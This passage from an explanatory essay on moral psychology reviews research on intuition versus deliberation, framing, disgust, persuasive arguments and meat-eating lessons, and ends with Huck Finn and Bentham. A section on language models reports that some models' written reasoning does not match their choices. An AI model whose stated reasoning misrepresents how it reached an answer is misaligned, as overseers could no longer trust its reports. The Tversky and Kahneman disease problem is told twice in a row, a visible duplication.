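|---|---|---|---|---|
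| Would you do it? | 80% | 11.6% | Fewer accepted | Confidence 0.66 points lower in conflict cases |
| Is it acceptable? | 66.3% | 12.6% | No significant change | Confidence 0.64 points lower |
| Is it acceptable? | 70.9% | 15.3% | No significant change | Difficulty and conflict 0.60 points higher |

The difference between the two acceptance columns shows that people understood the stories, because people who were guessing would have accepted both kinds of sacrifice equally often. Refusers felt more doubt when refusing meant that more people would die (last column), and high load didn't reduce this doubt in any of the experiments. When Białek and De Neys combined the results, the data for refusers favoured a statistical model in which load has no effect on doubt over one in which it does, by a factor of about 43.

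These results count against the default-interventionist model, because people who stopped at their first feeling shouldn't have had these doubts. A model in which deliberation starts alongside intuition can explain the doubts, but if deliberation caused them, occupying working memory should have weakened them. Białek and De Neys concluded that people notice both sides of the dilemma intuitively, as the hybrid model proposes.

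Białek and De Neys's conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence. Noticing that five is more than one may need so little working memory that remembering five dots at the same time doesn't interfere. Someone who believes that killing is always wrong can also be troubled by five deaths without having any intuition that the sacrifice is right. The experiments show that people who refuse usually take the numbers into account, but not that they feel any inclination to accept. Białek and De Neys also allow that Greene may have meant something like this, since nobody can understand a dilemma without seeing that there are reasons on both sides.

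The psychologist Gregory Koop looked for signs of doubt in how people moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to one of two answers in the upper corners. The default-interventionist model predicts that people who refuse to cause harm will move straight to their answer, while people who accept causing it will start towards refusing and then change direction. Koop found that the paths curved more in conflict dilemmas than in control dilemmas, and equally for both groups, so people on each side felt some pull from the other answer. The curves can't show whether that pull came from deliberation or from a second intuition.

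### Answering twice

Bence Bago and De Neys observed what happens to a verdict when the same person thinks again. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, then considered the dilemma carefully and answered a second time. Quinlan and Cohen summarise the results for conflict dilemmas, in roughly these proportions:

| First answer | Second answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the sacrifice | Accept | 74% |
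| Refuse | Accept | 11% |
| Refuse | Refuse | 10% |
| Accept | Refuse | The remaining 5% |

In 87.5% of the cases where participants ended by accepting, they had accepted from the start. So most utilitarian verdicts in this experiment did not result from overriding an earlier refusal, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such verdicts require deliberation.

The figures are more favourable to Greene in another respect. About half of the initial refusals became acceptances, but only about 6% of the initial acceptances became refusals. If people had just been answering inconsistently, about as many would have switched each way, but 11% of all answers switched to acceptance and 5% to refusal. Acceptance rose from 79% to 85%, though about 16% of answers changed. An experiment that compared only the totals would have missed most of these changes.

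### What many experiments show together

Other experimenters have compared separate groups of people, with inconsistent results. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), Tinghög and colleagues report one of the largest comparisons, in which 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian verdicts in 48.6% of cases and the group that waited in 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction to Greene's prediction. A separate experiment with 311 people found no significant effect of cognitive load.

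In 2014, Trémolière and Bonnefon found that cognitive load reduced acceptance of killing one person to save five but not of killing one to save 500. They concluded that large numbers make a utilitarian verdict easier to reach. The finding is hard to interpret, however, because critics pointed out that people without load accepted the sacrifice about as often for 5 as for 500. The difference in numbers affected only people under load or time pressure, who should have had the least capacity to think about it.

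In 2024, Paul Rehren combined 68 studies of moral judgement with 14,003 participants in total. He expressed each result as *g*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that deliberation led to more utilitarian verdicts. The average was 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12. The *p*-value was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

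Rehren also found signs that small studies contradicting Greene were missing from the published research. *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks Do Not Interfere with Utilitarian* (Houston, 2010) illustrates how this could happen, since it reports four online experiments but is a master's thesis rather than a journal article. A standard method for estimating the missing results added 17, which lowered the average to −0.02, or about zero. A harsher correction gave −0.11, but it tends to overcorrect.

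A year later, Fahrenwaldt and colleagues published a larger analysis, *Intuitive deontology?* (2025), which combined 731 effects from 139 studies. They found a small but statistically significant effect in Greene's favour, with an odds ratio of 1.18. The odds of a verdict are the chance of giving it divided by the chance of not giving it, and an odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.

The two results look contradictory, but they are on different scales. We can convert an odds ratio into a standardised difference by taking its natural logarithm and multiplying by √3/π, which is about 0.55:

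ln(1.18) × 0.55 ≈ 0.166 × 0.55 ≈ 0.09

If half of people refuse a sacrifice when they have time to think, their odds of refusing are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.18 raises those odds to 1.18 to 1 without time to think, so about 54% of people would refuse (1.18 ÷ 2.18).

| | Rehren | *Intuitive deontology?* |
|---|---|---|
| Result as reported | *g* = 0.06 (0.00 to 0.12) | Odds ratio 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26) |
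| Standardised difference | 0.06 | 0.09 (0.05 to 0.13) |
| Refusals, if 50% refuse with time to think | About 53% | About 54% |

The two analyses found effects of nearly the same size. They differ mainly in whether the effect is statistically distinguishable from zero, and a larger analysis can detect a smaller effect. Rehren's correction for missing studies makes even this small effect uncertain.

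An effect this small also explains why individual experiments disagree. An experiment that asked each person about one dilemma would need about 2,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 54%. Asking each person about several dilemmas would reduce that number, but Rehren's studies averaged about 195 people in total. With so few people, chance alone could make an experiment seem to support Greene, contradict him or show nothing.

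Deliberation can change individual verdicts even if its average effect is near zero. Bago and De Neys found changes in both directions, which partly cancel out in an average. Different dilemmas may also produce opposite effects. Results varied much more across the studies Rehren analysed than chance would predict, but the type of dilemma didn't explain the variation. The average effect was 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas and 0.05 in those that used only the difficult personal dilemmas Greene considers the best test. In studies that confirmed that their method affected deliberation, the average effect was statistically significant but still small, at 0.11.

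### Separating concern for lives from aversion to harm

Some of these experiments may have missed an effect because sacrificial dilemmas offer only two answers, so people can't give more utilitarian answers without giving fewer deontological ones.

In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski addressed this with a method called process dissociation. They used ordinary dilemmas, in which causing harm would prevent greater harm, and others in which it would do more harm than it prevented. The method estimates two probabilities from a person's answers. *U* is the probability that the consequences determine the answer, and *D* is the probability that aversion to harm determines it if the consequences don't.

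If consequences determine her answer, she refuses the harm when it isn't worthwhile and accepts it when it is. If aversion determines it, she refuses in both cases. If neither does, she accepts in both. This gives two equations:

refusals when the harm isn't worthwhile = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

refusals when the harm is worthwhile = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting the second from the first gives *U*. We can then find *D* by dividing refusals of worthwhile harm by 1 − *U*. Two invented people show what the method adds:

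| | Refuses harm that isn't worthwhile | Refuses worthwhile harm | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Ben | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Anna and Ben would look equally utilitarian in an ordinary experiment, because both accept 60% of worthwhile sacrifices. Process dissociation shows that Anna pays much more attention to consequences and is also more averse to harm. Ben accepts so many sacrifices mainly because neither consideration affects him much.

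When Conway and Gawronski gave people a string of characters to remember, *U* fell and *D* didn't, as Greene would predict, but the experiment had only 56 people. Rehren combined 12 studies that used the method, with 2,577 people in total, and found an average effect on *U* of 0.11. The confidence interval ran from −0.01 to 0.23, so the better measure gives a slightly larger but less certain estimate.

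Cognitive load might instead make people less willing to act. In most sacrificial dilemmas, the utilitarian choice is to act and the deontological choice is to do nothing, so Gawronski and colleagues developed a model with a third quantity, a general preference for inaction. They found that load affected this preference but not people's sensitivity to consequences.

Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, separated the utilitarian choice from action by writing two versions of each dilemma. In one version of the trolley case, the participant can divert the trolley. In the other, a friend is about to divert it and the participant can stop him, so the utilitarian choice is to do nothing. The study gave 102 students both versions of this case and three other dilemmas. High cognitive load made students more likely to choose the utilitarian option when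 they had to act, and made no difference when they only had to let the friend act.

Białek and De Neys found the opposite in their first experiment, which used the same four basic dilemmas, similar dot patterns and a similar question. Zheng and colleagues suggest that load stops people from dwelling on their own responsibility for the harm. If so, deliberation sometimes gives people reasons to refuse. Chance could also explain much of the difference between two experiments of this size.

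### People who reason more

Researchers can also compare the verdicts of people who differ in how well or how much they reason, without interfering with their reasoning. In eight studies with 4,204 people, Patil and colleagues measured reasoning with questionnaires, performance on tasks and brain anatomy. People with higher scores preferred utilitarian solutions more, but their scores were unrelated to their concern about causing harm. This is good evidence against the idea that strong reasoners accept sacrifices only because they are less concerned about causing harm.

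In *Not all who ponder count costs* (2019), Byrd and Conway used process dissociation to measure utilitarian and deontological tendencies separately, and found that their links to reasoning depend on the kind of reasoning. People who did well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers, had stronger utilitarian tendencies but no stronger deontological ones. In its best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who were good at judging logical arguments had stronger tendencies of both kinds.

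We would expect the second result if people can reason from duties as well as from numbers, as Ruth did. Someone who is good at logic might be especially likely to find and follow an argument like hers, so careful thinking doesn't reliably predict a utilitarian verdict.

These studies show a clearer link with utilitarian verdicts than the experiments on load and time pressure do. One explanation is that years of reasoning change a person's intuitions, so a deadline makes little difference. Many participants in Bago and De Neys's experiment quickly gave utilitarian verdicts, which fits this explanation. But people who do well on puzzles may also differ in other ways. For example, they might be more willing to accept an unlikely premise, such as that one man's body would stop a trolley.

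### Can an answer reveal how someone reasoned?

Quinlan and Cohen have a more basic objection to this research. When psychologists call an answer "utilitarian" or "deontological", they often treat it as evidence of how the person reached it. Quinlan and Cohen argue that this depends on three assumptions:

1. **Exclusivity:** people use only these two kinds of reasoning on a dilemma.
2. **Prescription:** each kind of reasoning always leads to the same answer.
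3. **Infallibility:** people never make mistakes when they use either kind.

If half of a group accepts a sacrifice and half refuses, it does not follow that half reasoned from consequences and half from duty. Everyone might have answered at random. Some who refused might have counted years of life instead of lives and preferred to save one child rather than five very old people. Or everyone might have tried to work out the best consequences, and half got it wrong.

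Quinlan and Cohen say process dissociation depends on the same assumptions. In its equations, a person whose answer depends on consequences always accepts harm when the benefits outweigh it and refuses it when they don't. If she misreads the numbers, the method scores her answer as if she hadn't considered the consequences.

A single answer is weak evidence of how a person reached it. Groups can still be compared if mistakes are equally common in each, but cognitive load probably causes more mistakes. If 80% of people accept a sacrifice without load, and load makes one person in ten answer at random, acceptance falls to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%, which looks like support for Greene. If only 20% accept without load, the same mistakes raise acceptance to 23%, which looks like evidence against him. Experimenters can check for this by including no-conflict dilemmas, where random answers would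 also raise the low rate of acceptance. Białek and De Neys found no such rise in their first experiment, so random answers probably don't explain why load reduced acceptance there.

Quinlan and Cohen favour a single-process theory, in which people compare the value of the two options, gathering evidence until one seems clearly better. The closer the values, the more slowly they answer. On this account, people are less willing to push a man than to flip a switch because they start with a stronger bias towards doing nothing in the pushing case. Quinlan and Cohen report that this model explains over 90% of the variation in choices and response times, so people could produce the usual pattern of verdicts without switching between two systems. But a person can still arrive at one of the values by working through an argument, and we can't tell from the model alone whether she did.

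They also say that no result could prove Greene wrong, because he never specifies exactly when the emotional process operates or how the two processes compete. This is fair criticism of how some of his supporters interpret their data, but it goes too far. Greene's prediction that load would make utilitarian verdicts slower or rarer is testable, since Quinlan and Cohen themselves argue that the evidence fails to support it.

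Greene's best defence of that prediction is that people under cognitive load can take longer and reach the same verdict, as they seemed to do in 2008. That would explain why load slows utilitarian verdicts without making them much rarer. But people with a deadline can't take longer, and the hurried group in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* still gave about as many utilitarian verdicts as the group that had to wait. If those verdicts needed a long chain of reasoning, a deadline should have prevented many of them.

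## How far arguments, framing and first impressions move a verdict

Extra time to deliberate changes moral verdicts very little on average, but people may spend that time going over the answer they already have. To find out whether reasons change verdicts, experimenters have to give people reasons, or make them produce some, and then see what they decide. Any effect should be compared with the effects of things that are not reasons, since verdicts also change with wording, such as whether a story says that some people will be "saved" or that others will "die".

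### Saved or dead

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published a problem about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. Some participants chose between two programmes:

- Programme A will save 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

Other participants read this instead:

- Under programme C, 400 people will die.
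- Under programme D, there is a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 will.

In a 1981 study by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between programme A, which would save 200 people, and programme B, which had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. A second group chose between the same two options described by deaths. Under programme C, 400 people would die, and under programme D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group 72% chose A, but in the second only 22% chose C. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

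*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in total. The average framing effect was 0.50 standard deviations, the unit Rehren used for deliberation. But small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing, and many results lay right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. McDonald's team suspected that journals had rejected weaker results, or that researchers had adjusted their analyses until they reached the threshold. When the team added estimates for 93 missing results, the average fell to 0.22.

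If half of people choose the certain option when the story describes the outcomes as deaths, an effect of 0.22 means that about 60% choose it when the story describes them as lives saved, and an effect of 0.50 means that about 71% do. Tversky and Kahneman's result is about 1.2 on the same scale, so wording usually has a smaller effect than their famous example suggests.

Wording had about the same effect on students as on other people, and about the same effect whether or not the story involved deaths. However, about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or a close variant of it, so the average is much better evidence about that problem than about moral judgement in general. There is also some evidence from trolley cases. In 1996 Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that more people agreed to act when the story was worded in terms of saving than when it was worded in terms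 of killing.

Some critics deny that the two wordings are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves open what happens to the other 400, and a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will live. If so, the two wordings give different information, and people are right to respond to the difference. McDonald and colleagues reply that critics would have to argue this case by case, and that people are still unreliable wherever two frames are equivalent.

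An average effect doesn't measure how many people the wording influences. If 15 people in 100 go along with the wording and five react against it, the groups will differ by ten points, although the wording has changed 20 verdicts. An earlier review subtracted one group's percentage from the other's and concluded that about 80% of moral intuitions survive a change of frame, but McDonald's team rejects that method. Showing the same person both versions would be more informative, but only 19 of the 109 articles the team used did so.

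### Which case comes first

People who judge Footbridge before Switch usually judge Switch more harshly than people who start with it. In the study that Greene used against deontologists, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of cases also affects professional philosophers. In 2015 they tested whether reflection or expertise reduces such effects. Philosophers and other academics judged trolley cases and a version of the disease problem. The experimenters made some of them wait before answering and encouraged them to consider variants of the case and other ways of describing it.

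The delay didn't reduce the effects of order or wording, and the philosophers were as susceptible as the other academics. The philosophers were no less susceptible if they knew the trolley problem well, said they already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on the issue.

It is reasonable to let one verdict inform another. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that diverting the trolley also kills an innocent man. But the two cases are equally similar in either order, so a person who took the similarity into account consistently would reach the same pair of verdicts whichever case she heard first. We would most expect this consistency from philosophers who have argued about both cases for years, but despite their arguments, the order can evidently still affect their verdicts.

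### Bad smells and bitter drinks

Psychologists once thought that even irrelevant surroundings could move a moral verdict. In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and colleagues reported that people judged others more harshly near a foul smell or at a filthy desk. These findings fit Haidt's view, as did his experiment with hypnotised participants, because nobody would give a smell as a reason for a moral judgement.

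In 2015 the psychologists Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined 50 published and unpublished studies in which experimenters had disgusted people by some means unrelated to the story they were judging. On average, disgust made moral judgements slightly harsher (d = 0.11), but the effect vanished when Landy and Goodwin corrected for missing studies. In 2020, eleven teams repeated an experiment in which a bitter drink had seemed to make people's judgements harsher. They tested over a thousand participants and found no clear effect.

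| What the experimenters changed | Average effect | After correction for missing studies |
|---|---|---|
| Positive instead of negative wording | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| More deliberation (Rehren) | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Disgust from an unrelated source | 0.11 | −0.01 |

The corrections are rough, but only the framing effect clearly remains after correction. The disgust studies also give reason for caution about the rest of this literature, because striking results from small experiments supported a broad account of moral judgement for years. The disgust studies concern only disgust unrelated to the act being judged, so someone who condemns Julie and Mark may well do so because their act disgusts her.

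### Making people produce reasons

Asking people for more reasons to do something can make them less willing to do it. Tage Rai and Keith Holyoak found this effect in 2010 when they asked people for reasons to sacrifice one life to save others. People probably find a long list hard to complete and treat the difficulty as a sign that the case is weak.

Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski gave people 48 dilemmas. They told some to think about reasons for their answers, without specifying how many, and others to rely on their intuitions. In some dilemmas a norm forbade the act, such as the norm against lying, and in others a norm required it, such as the norm of helping people in need. The researchers then used Gawronski's model to estimate how far each group's answers depended on consequences, norms and a general preference for inaction.

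*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025), an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, reports three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 participants. In all three, people who thought about reasons were more sensitive to norms. They were more sensitive to consequences only in the experiment with 249 participants. Their preference for acting or not acting rose in one experiment, fell in another and stayed the same in the third. The time people took didn't explain their greater sensitivity to norms. Thinking in general didn't explain it either, because another group, whom the experimenters told to think about their intuitions, showed no such increase.

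These results are awkward for Greene. He could answer that people choose the reason that is easiest to put into words, and "it is wrong to lie" is easier than an estimate of everybody's welfare. The experimenters didn't control which reasons people thought of, so they can't rule this out. But Greene would be conceding a lot, because his answer means that reasoning about a dilemma can make a person more deontological. We would expect many people to find a reason like Ruth's fourth line, that it is wrong to mislead people who rely on you.

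### Reasons that arrive after the decision

Most arguments reach people who have already formed an opinion. *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter in Mercier and Sperber's 2017 book, considers whether a person reasoning alone might overcome her moral intuitions, and whether reason might be so weak in moral matters that even sound arguments change nobody's mind.

The evidence suggests that reasons rarely change the minds of people who have already made a moral decision. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, then to choose again after reading reasons for their option, for the other one, or for both. People who read only opposing reasons were the most likely to switch, but the effect was small even when the reasons were strong. Participants also rated reasons on their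 own side as better, whatever strategy they said they had used to make their first decision. Ahmadi, in *اثرناپذیري تصمیم هاي اخلاقی از دلیل هاي منطقی*, reports the same pattern from Iran, where few people changed their decision and the first choice largely predicted the last.

People who change their verdict have not necessarily responded to a reason. In his thesis, Rehren (2020) used sacrificial dilemmas and two questionnaires about moral values to study how stable moral judgements are over time. Some people's judgements changed, but he could not easily explain this by saying that they had reconsidered the reasons. An experiment on persuasion therefore needs a comparison group, as Stanley and colleagues had, to show how many people would have changed their answer anyway.

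People who keep their verdict after hearing an opposing argument may do so because they already knew the reasons, not because they are stubborn. Most people who refuse to push the man know that five people will die, so reading it again gives them nothing new to consider. Białek and De Neys found that people who refuse a sacrifice already feel some doubt because of the numbers, so the opposing argument has probably already influenced them as much as it will. Similarly, Tom is unlikely to persuade a reluctant Ruth by reminding her that they are old friends, because she has already taken the friendship into account. Telling her something she doesn't know would be more likely to work.

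Bias in how people rate reasons is harder to excuse, because someone who rates reasons as good when they support her decision and poor when they don't loses an independent check on that decision. The constraint-satisfaction network would produce this pattern.

### Arguments before the decision

In four online experiments published in 2023, a total of 3,635 people each read either Switch or Footbridge and rated from 1 to 7 how permissible it was to sacrifice one person to save five. Before rating, some read eight or nine arguments against the usual verdict on their case (against diverting the trolley in Switch, for pushing the man in Footbridge) and ticked those they were considering. Others read arguments for the usual verdict, a mixture, or none.

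Arguments against the usual verdict made people rate the diversion in Switch as less permissible in all four experiments, but had a reliable effect in Footbridge in only one. Arguments for the usual verdict made no difference in either case, perhaps because people had already thought of them. People who read a mixture of both kinds ticked about four arguments for the usual verdict for every three against it.

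The last two experiments added a wait of two minutes. Waiting alone had no effect, which agrees with the small effects of deliberation time in other studies. But a wait *after* the arguments made them more effective in Switch:

| What people did in Switch | Average rating, 1,001 participants | Average rating, 1,029 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Read the arguments, then answered | 4.38 | 4.34 |
| Waited, read the arguments, then answered | 4.38 | 4.27 |
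| Read the arguments, waited, then answered | 3.94 | 3.73 |

The participant numbers are totals for each experiment, including the people who judged Footbridge. The benefit of waiting was barely significant in the first experiment and clearer in the repeat. Time to think seems to help only after people have heard the argument.

The experimenters interpreted the difference between the two cases as evidence that arguments work better against weak intuitions. This is plausible, but they did not directly vary the strength of an intuition. The two cases also came with different arguments, and it may be easier to argue well against diverting a trolley than for pushing a man off a bridge. The experimenters also did not ask participants for their views beforehand, so some people in the Switch group must have read arguments for a view they already held.

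### A good argument about Julie and Mark

In 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene used the story of Julie and Mark to test whether the quality of an argument matters. Participants read either a weak or a strong argument that what the siblings did was acceptable. The weak one was, roughly, that their lovemaking added to the love in the world. The strong one was that humans evolved to find incest disgusting because it tends to produce children with genetic diseases, and that since Julie and Mark used two kinds of contraception, the disgust is no guide to whether they did wrong.

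Some participants had to give a verdict straight away, while others first reflected for two minutes. Participants given the strong argument were more accepting than those given the weak one, but only if they had reflected first.

This result is harder for Haidt to explain than most. If arguments persuade by triggering new feelings, it isn't obvious why people should need two minutes, or why that time should help the better argument rather than the worse one. He can answer that a feeling may take time to form and that a good argument is more likely to produce one. But to someone listening to the argument, a process that takes time and separates good arguments from bad ones looks very much like reasoning, even if it feels like something else.

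The experiment used only one story, and another result in the same paper failed to replicate. Paxton, Ungar and Greene had also reported that taking the Cognitive Reflection Test made people more utilitarian in the dilemmas that followed. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the paper's findings. In the one it describes, taking the test first did not make people more utilitarian. The 2023 experiments give some indirect support to the finding about time, since arguments also had more effect there after a two-minute wait.

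### Lessons about meat

Laboratory experiments measure what people say a few minutes after reading an argument. Schwitzgebel had reason to doubt that reading one affects what they do. In a survey of American professors, he and Joshua Rust found that 60% of ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammal meat regularly, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet the ethicists were not significantly less likely to say they had eaten it at their last evening meal.

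Schwitzgebel, Brad Cokelet and Peter Singer then assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read a philosophical article, could watch a related video and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of those who had studied meat agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29% of those who had studied charity.

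The researchers also obtained 13,642 campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Among students who had studied meat, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while it stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity. A single lesson therefore cut meat purchases by about a seventh. This result is more convincing than a change on a rating scale, because the students were buying their own lunch and had no experimenter to please. The receipts cover only campus purchases, though, and some students may have eaten more meat elsewhere.

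The trial couldn't show which part of the lesson had worked, and a video of suffering animals might have had more effect than the article. In a further trial with 730 students, everyone read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, but only half watched footage of factory farms. Before the lesson, 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and 54% agreed a few days later. The footage made no detectable difference to their opinions. Campus receipts showed that meat fell from 30% of these students' purchases to 23%, while its share stayed constant among 226 students who had not had the lesson.

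Haidt can still argue that the discussion fits his model, which allows people to influence one another without argument. Students talked with their classmates and with a teaching assistant they may have liked. But the change is difficult to see as rationalisation, because most of these students ate meat, and reasons that served their existing habits would have led them to defend eating it.

The economists Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante gave students a 50-minute talk about meat's effects on the climate and health. The students bought about 9% less meat than a comparison group, and the difference persisted for three years. The talk was mostly factual, so it may have worked by correcting beliefs rather than changing values.

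### Switching reasoning on in a language model

Experimenters can't switch off a person's reasoning, but they can do something similar with many language models, programs that generate text piece by piece. Some models have a setting that makes them write out reasoning before they answer, and changing it doesn't alter the weights, the numbers learned in training.

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, used this setting to compare verdicts on 100 scenarios. Reasoning flipped 1% of verdicts for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. The ethical theory the models named as the basis for their answers changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. Some of these flips may be noise, since a model sometimes gave different verdicts when Madur repeated a question without changing the setting.

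Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) found in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* that reasoning made five of seven model families blame patients more for illnesses they had helped to cause. Most models still chose at random which patient should get a kidney.

The order of reasoning and answering seems to matter for models too. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight mostly small or older models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They measured how often a model preferred inaction regardless of the result, for example by declining to have an injured deer put down and also declining to stop a friend from doing it. On average, reasoning before answering reduced this bias. Giving a tentative answer and then arguing against it increased the bias, perhaps because the later reasoning defended the first answer.

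Reasoning can also affect what a model does. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked small models which act was right in a scenario, and separately put them in the place of the person acting under pressure. Reasoning about the stakes moved OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards the act they had judged right, more than restating the situation did. But in scenarios where obeying a written rule would harm someone, reasoning moved them away from protecting that person. OLMo-3 moved towards obeying the rule, and Llama-3.1 moved towards contacting whoever could approve an exception, which would come too late to help. In Ng's experiments, people who thought about reasons also became more sensitive to norms.

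These models are only loosely comparable to people. All of them were probably trained on a great deal of text about trolley problems. In Madur's experiment, "reasoning" meant an average of 33 tokens (words or parts of words) for Claude and 2,639 for Qwen. A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, and Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that some models' justifications didn't fit their choices. Models also don't give up halfway because they find thinking unpleasant, which is one of the main reasons people's arguments fail.

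### When an argument wins

De Neys's idea that each intuition has a strength helps explain why good arguments so often leave verdicts unchanged. Suppose someone's intuition against pushing the man has a strength of 0.9, her intuition in favour has a strength of 0.3, and an argument for pushing adds 0.2. The case for pushing rises to 0.5, so she still refuses. If her intuitions about diverting the trolley are 0.6 in favour and 0.5 against, an argument against diverting that also adds 0.2 changes her verdict, because those intuitions were closer in strength to begin with.

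This can't be the whole explanation, because the 2023 experiments used a seven-point scale, which should have shown a partial shift in Footbridge as well. Strong feelings probably also reduce the weight people give to an argument, as they would in the constraint-satisfaction network.

One way round this is to argue against the feeling instead of trying to outweigh it. Paxton's strong argument gave people a reason to think that their disgust was responding to a danger that Julie and Mark had avoided. If an argument of this kind halved the intuition against pushing from 0.9 to 0.45, the extra 0.2 for pushing would be enough to change the verdict. Nobody has tested directly whether such arguments are more persuasive than others of equal quality. This would be worth testing because Greene's whole case against our reaction to Footbridge is an argument of this type.

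The lessons about meat succeeded for a different reason, because many students ate meat out of habit, without a strong moral conviction that it was right. The argument had to overcome their appetite rather than a moral belief. A 50-minute class seems much less likely to have as large an effect on people's views on abortion, where both sides already feel strongly and have heard the arguments.

Tom's best chance with Ruth is therefore to tell her something new before she replies. If he explains that the job is in the warehouse's office and that he will never handle stock, he removes the support for her second line and probably weakens her reluctance too, since it was partly a response to the risk. He should also let her sleep on it. If she has already written back to say no, she will weigh the same explanation against her decision and the reasons she has since found for it.

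## When to trust intuition and when to trust argument

Whether an argument ought to change Ruth's mind is a separate question from whether it will. She could be right to resist a clever argument, or wrong to trust a strong feeling. An essay from the 1780s and a famous episode in a novel show how both can happen.

### Huckleberry Finn and Jeremy Bentham

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a white boy from Missouri travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they get close to the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, pointed out that every reason Huck can think of is a reason to turn Jim in. His reasons amount to something like this:

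1. Jim belongs to Miss Watson.
2. Helping Jim escape takes him away from her.
3. She has never done Huck any harm.
4. It is wrong to take what belongs to someone who has done you no harm.
5. So Huck is doing wrong, and ought to turn Jim in (from 1, 2, 3 and 4).

Huck paddles off to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth and can't. He says the man is white, and thinks he is weak for saying it.

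Bennett describes this as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. By sympathy he means any feeling for another person, such as pity, as distinct from a moral judgement. In his view the opposite happened with Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, who kept his human sympathies but overruled them on principle. Holton disputes this in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*. He finds no evidence that Himmler felt any sympathy for his victims, and Himmler said in the speech Bennett quotes that Germans owed decency only to people of their own blood. If Himmler felt no sympathy, he is not an example of principle overruling it, but he still shows how much harm a person can do on principle.

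Philosophers also disagree about what moved Huck. Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, suggests that he responds to Jim's humanity, and so acts for the reason that makes the act right even though he believes it is wrong. Holton thinks Huck is simply confused. In the version Twain later read aloud on tour, Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". This dispute is mainly about how much credit Huck deserves. On either reading his feeling was a better guide than his argument, and Twain agreed, writing that "a sound heart is a safer guide than an ill-trained conscience".

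But Huck went wrong because line 1 of his argument is false, not because he reasoned. His conclusion follows from his premises. Everyone he knew accepted line 1, and as Bennett notes, it never occurs to Huck that nobody can own a person. A better argument would have supported his sympathy for Jim.

Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, reached a better judgement by argument than the people around him did by feeling. In his day England hanged men for having sex with each other. *Offences Against One's Self* (1978), which Bentham wrote in about 1785 and never published, is the first known English argument for changing that law. He felt disgust himself and called the acts abominations, but he said he had tormented himself for years looking for a good reason to punish them so severely, and could find none in their effects on people's happiness. He argued that the act hurts neither partner,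 since both are willing, and gives nobody else cause for alarm.

Bentham then went through the usual justifications one at a time. The French writer Montesquieu had suggested that the practice weakens men, but Bentham pointed out that it was common among the ancient Greeks and Romans, who had a reputation for strength and courage. Others feared the population would shrink. Bentham replied that men have far more sexual energy than reproduction requires, and that anyone who would burn men for failing to have children ought to roast monks over a slow fire. He took the worry that women would lose husbands more seriously, because he thought women's interests counted as much as men's, but he found little reason to expect it.

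He concluded that the real motive for the punishment was antipathy. He accepted that disgust counts for something because it is a kind of pain. But if dislike were a good enough reason to punish, a king could punish anybody he disliked, and a Protestant who wanted to burn men for sodomy could not consistently condemn the Spanish for burning Moors.

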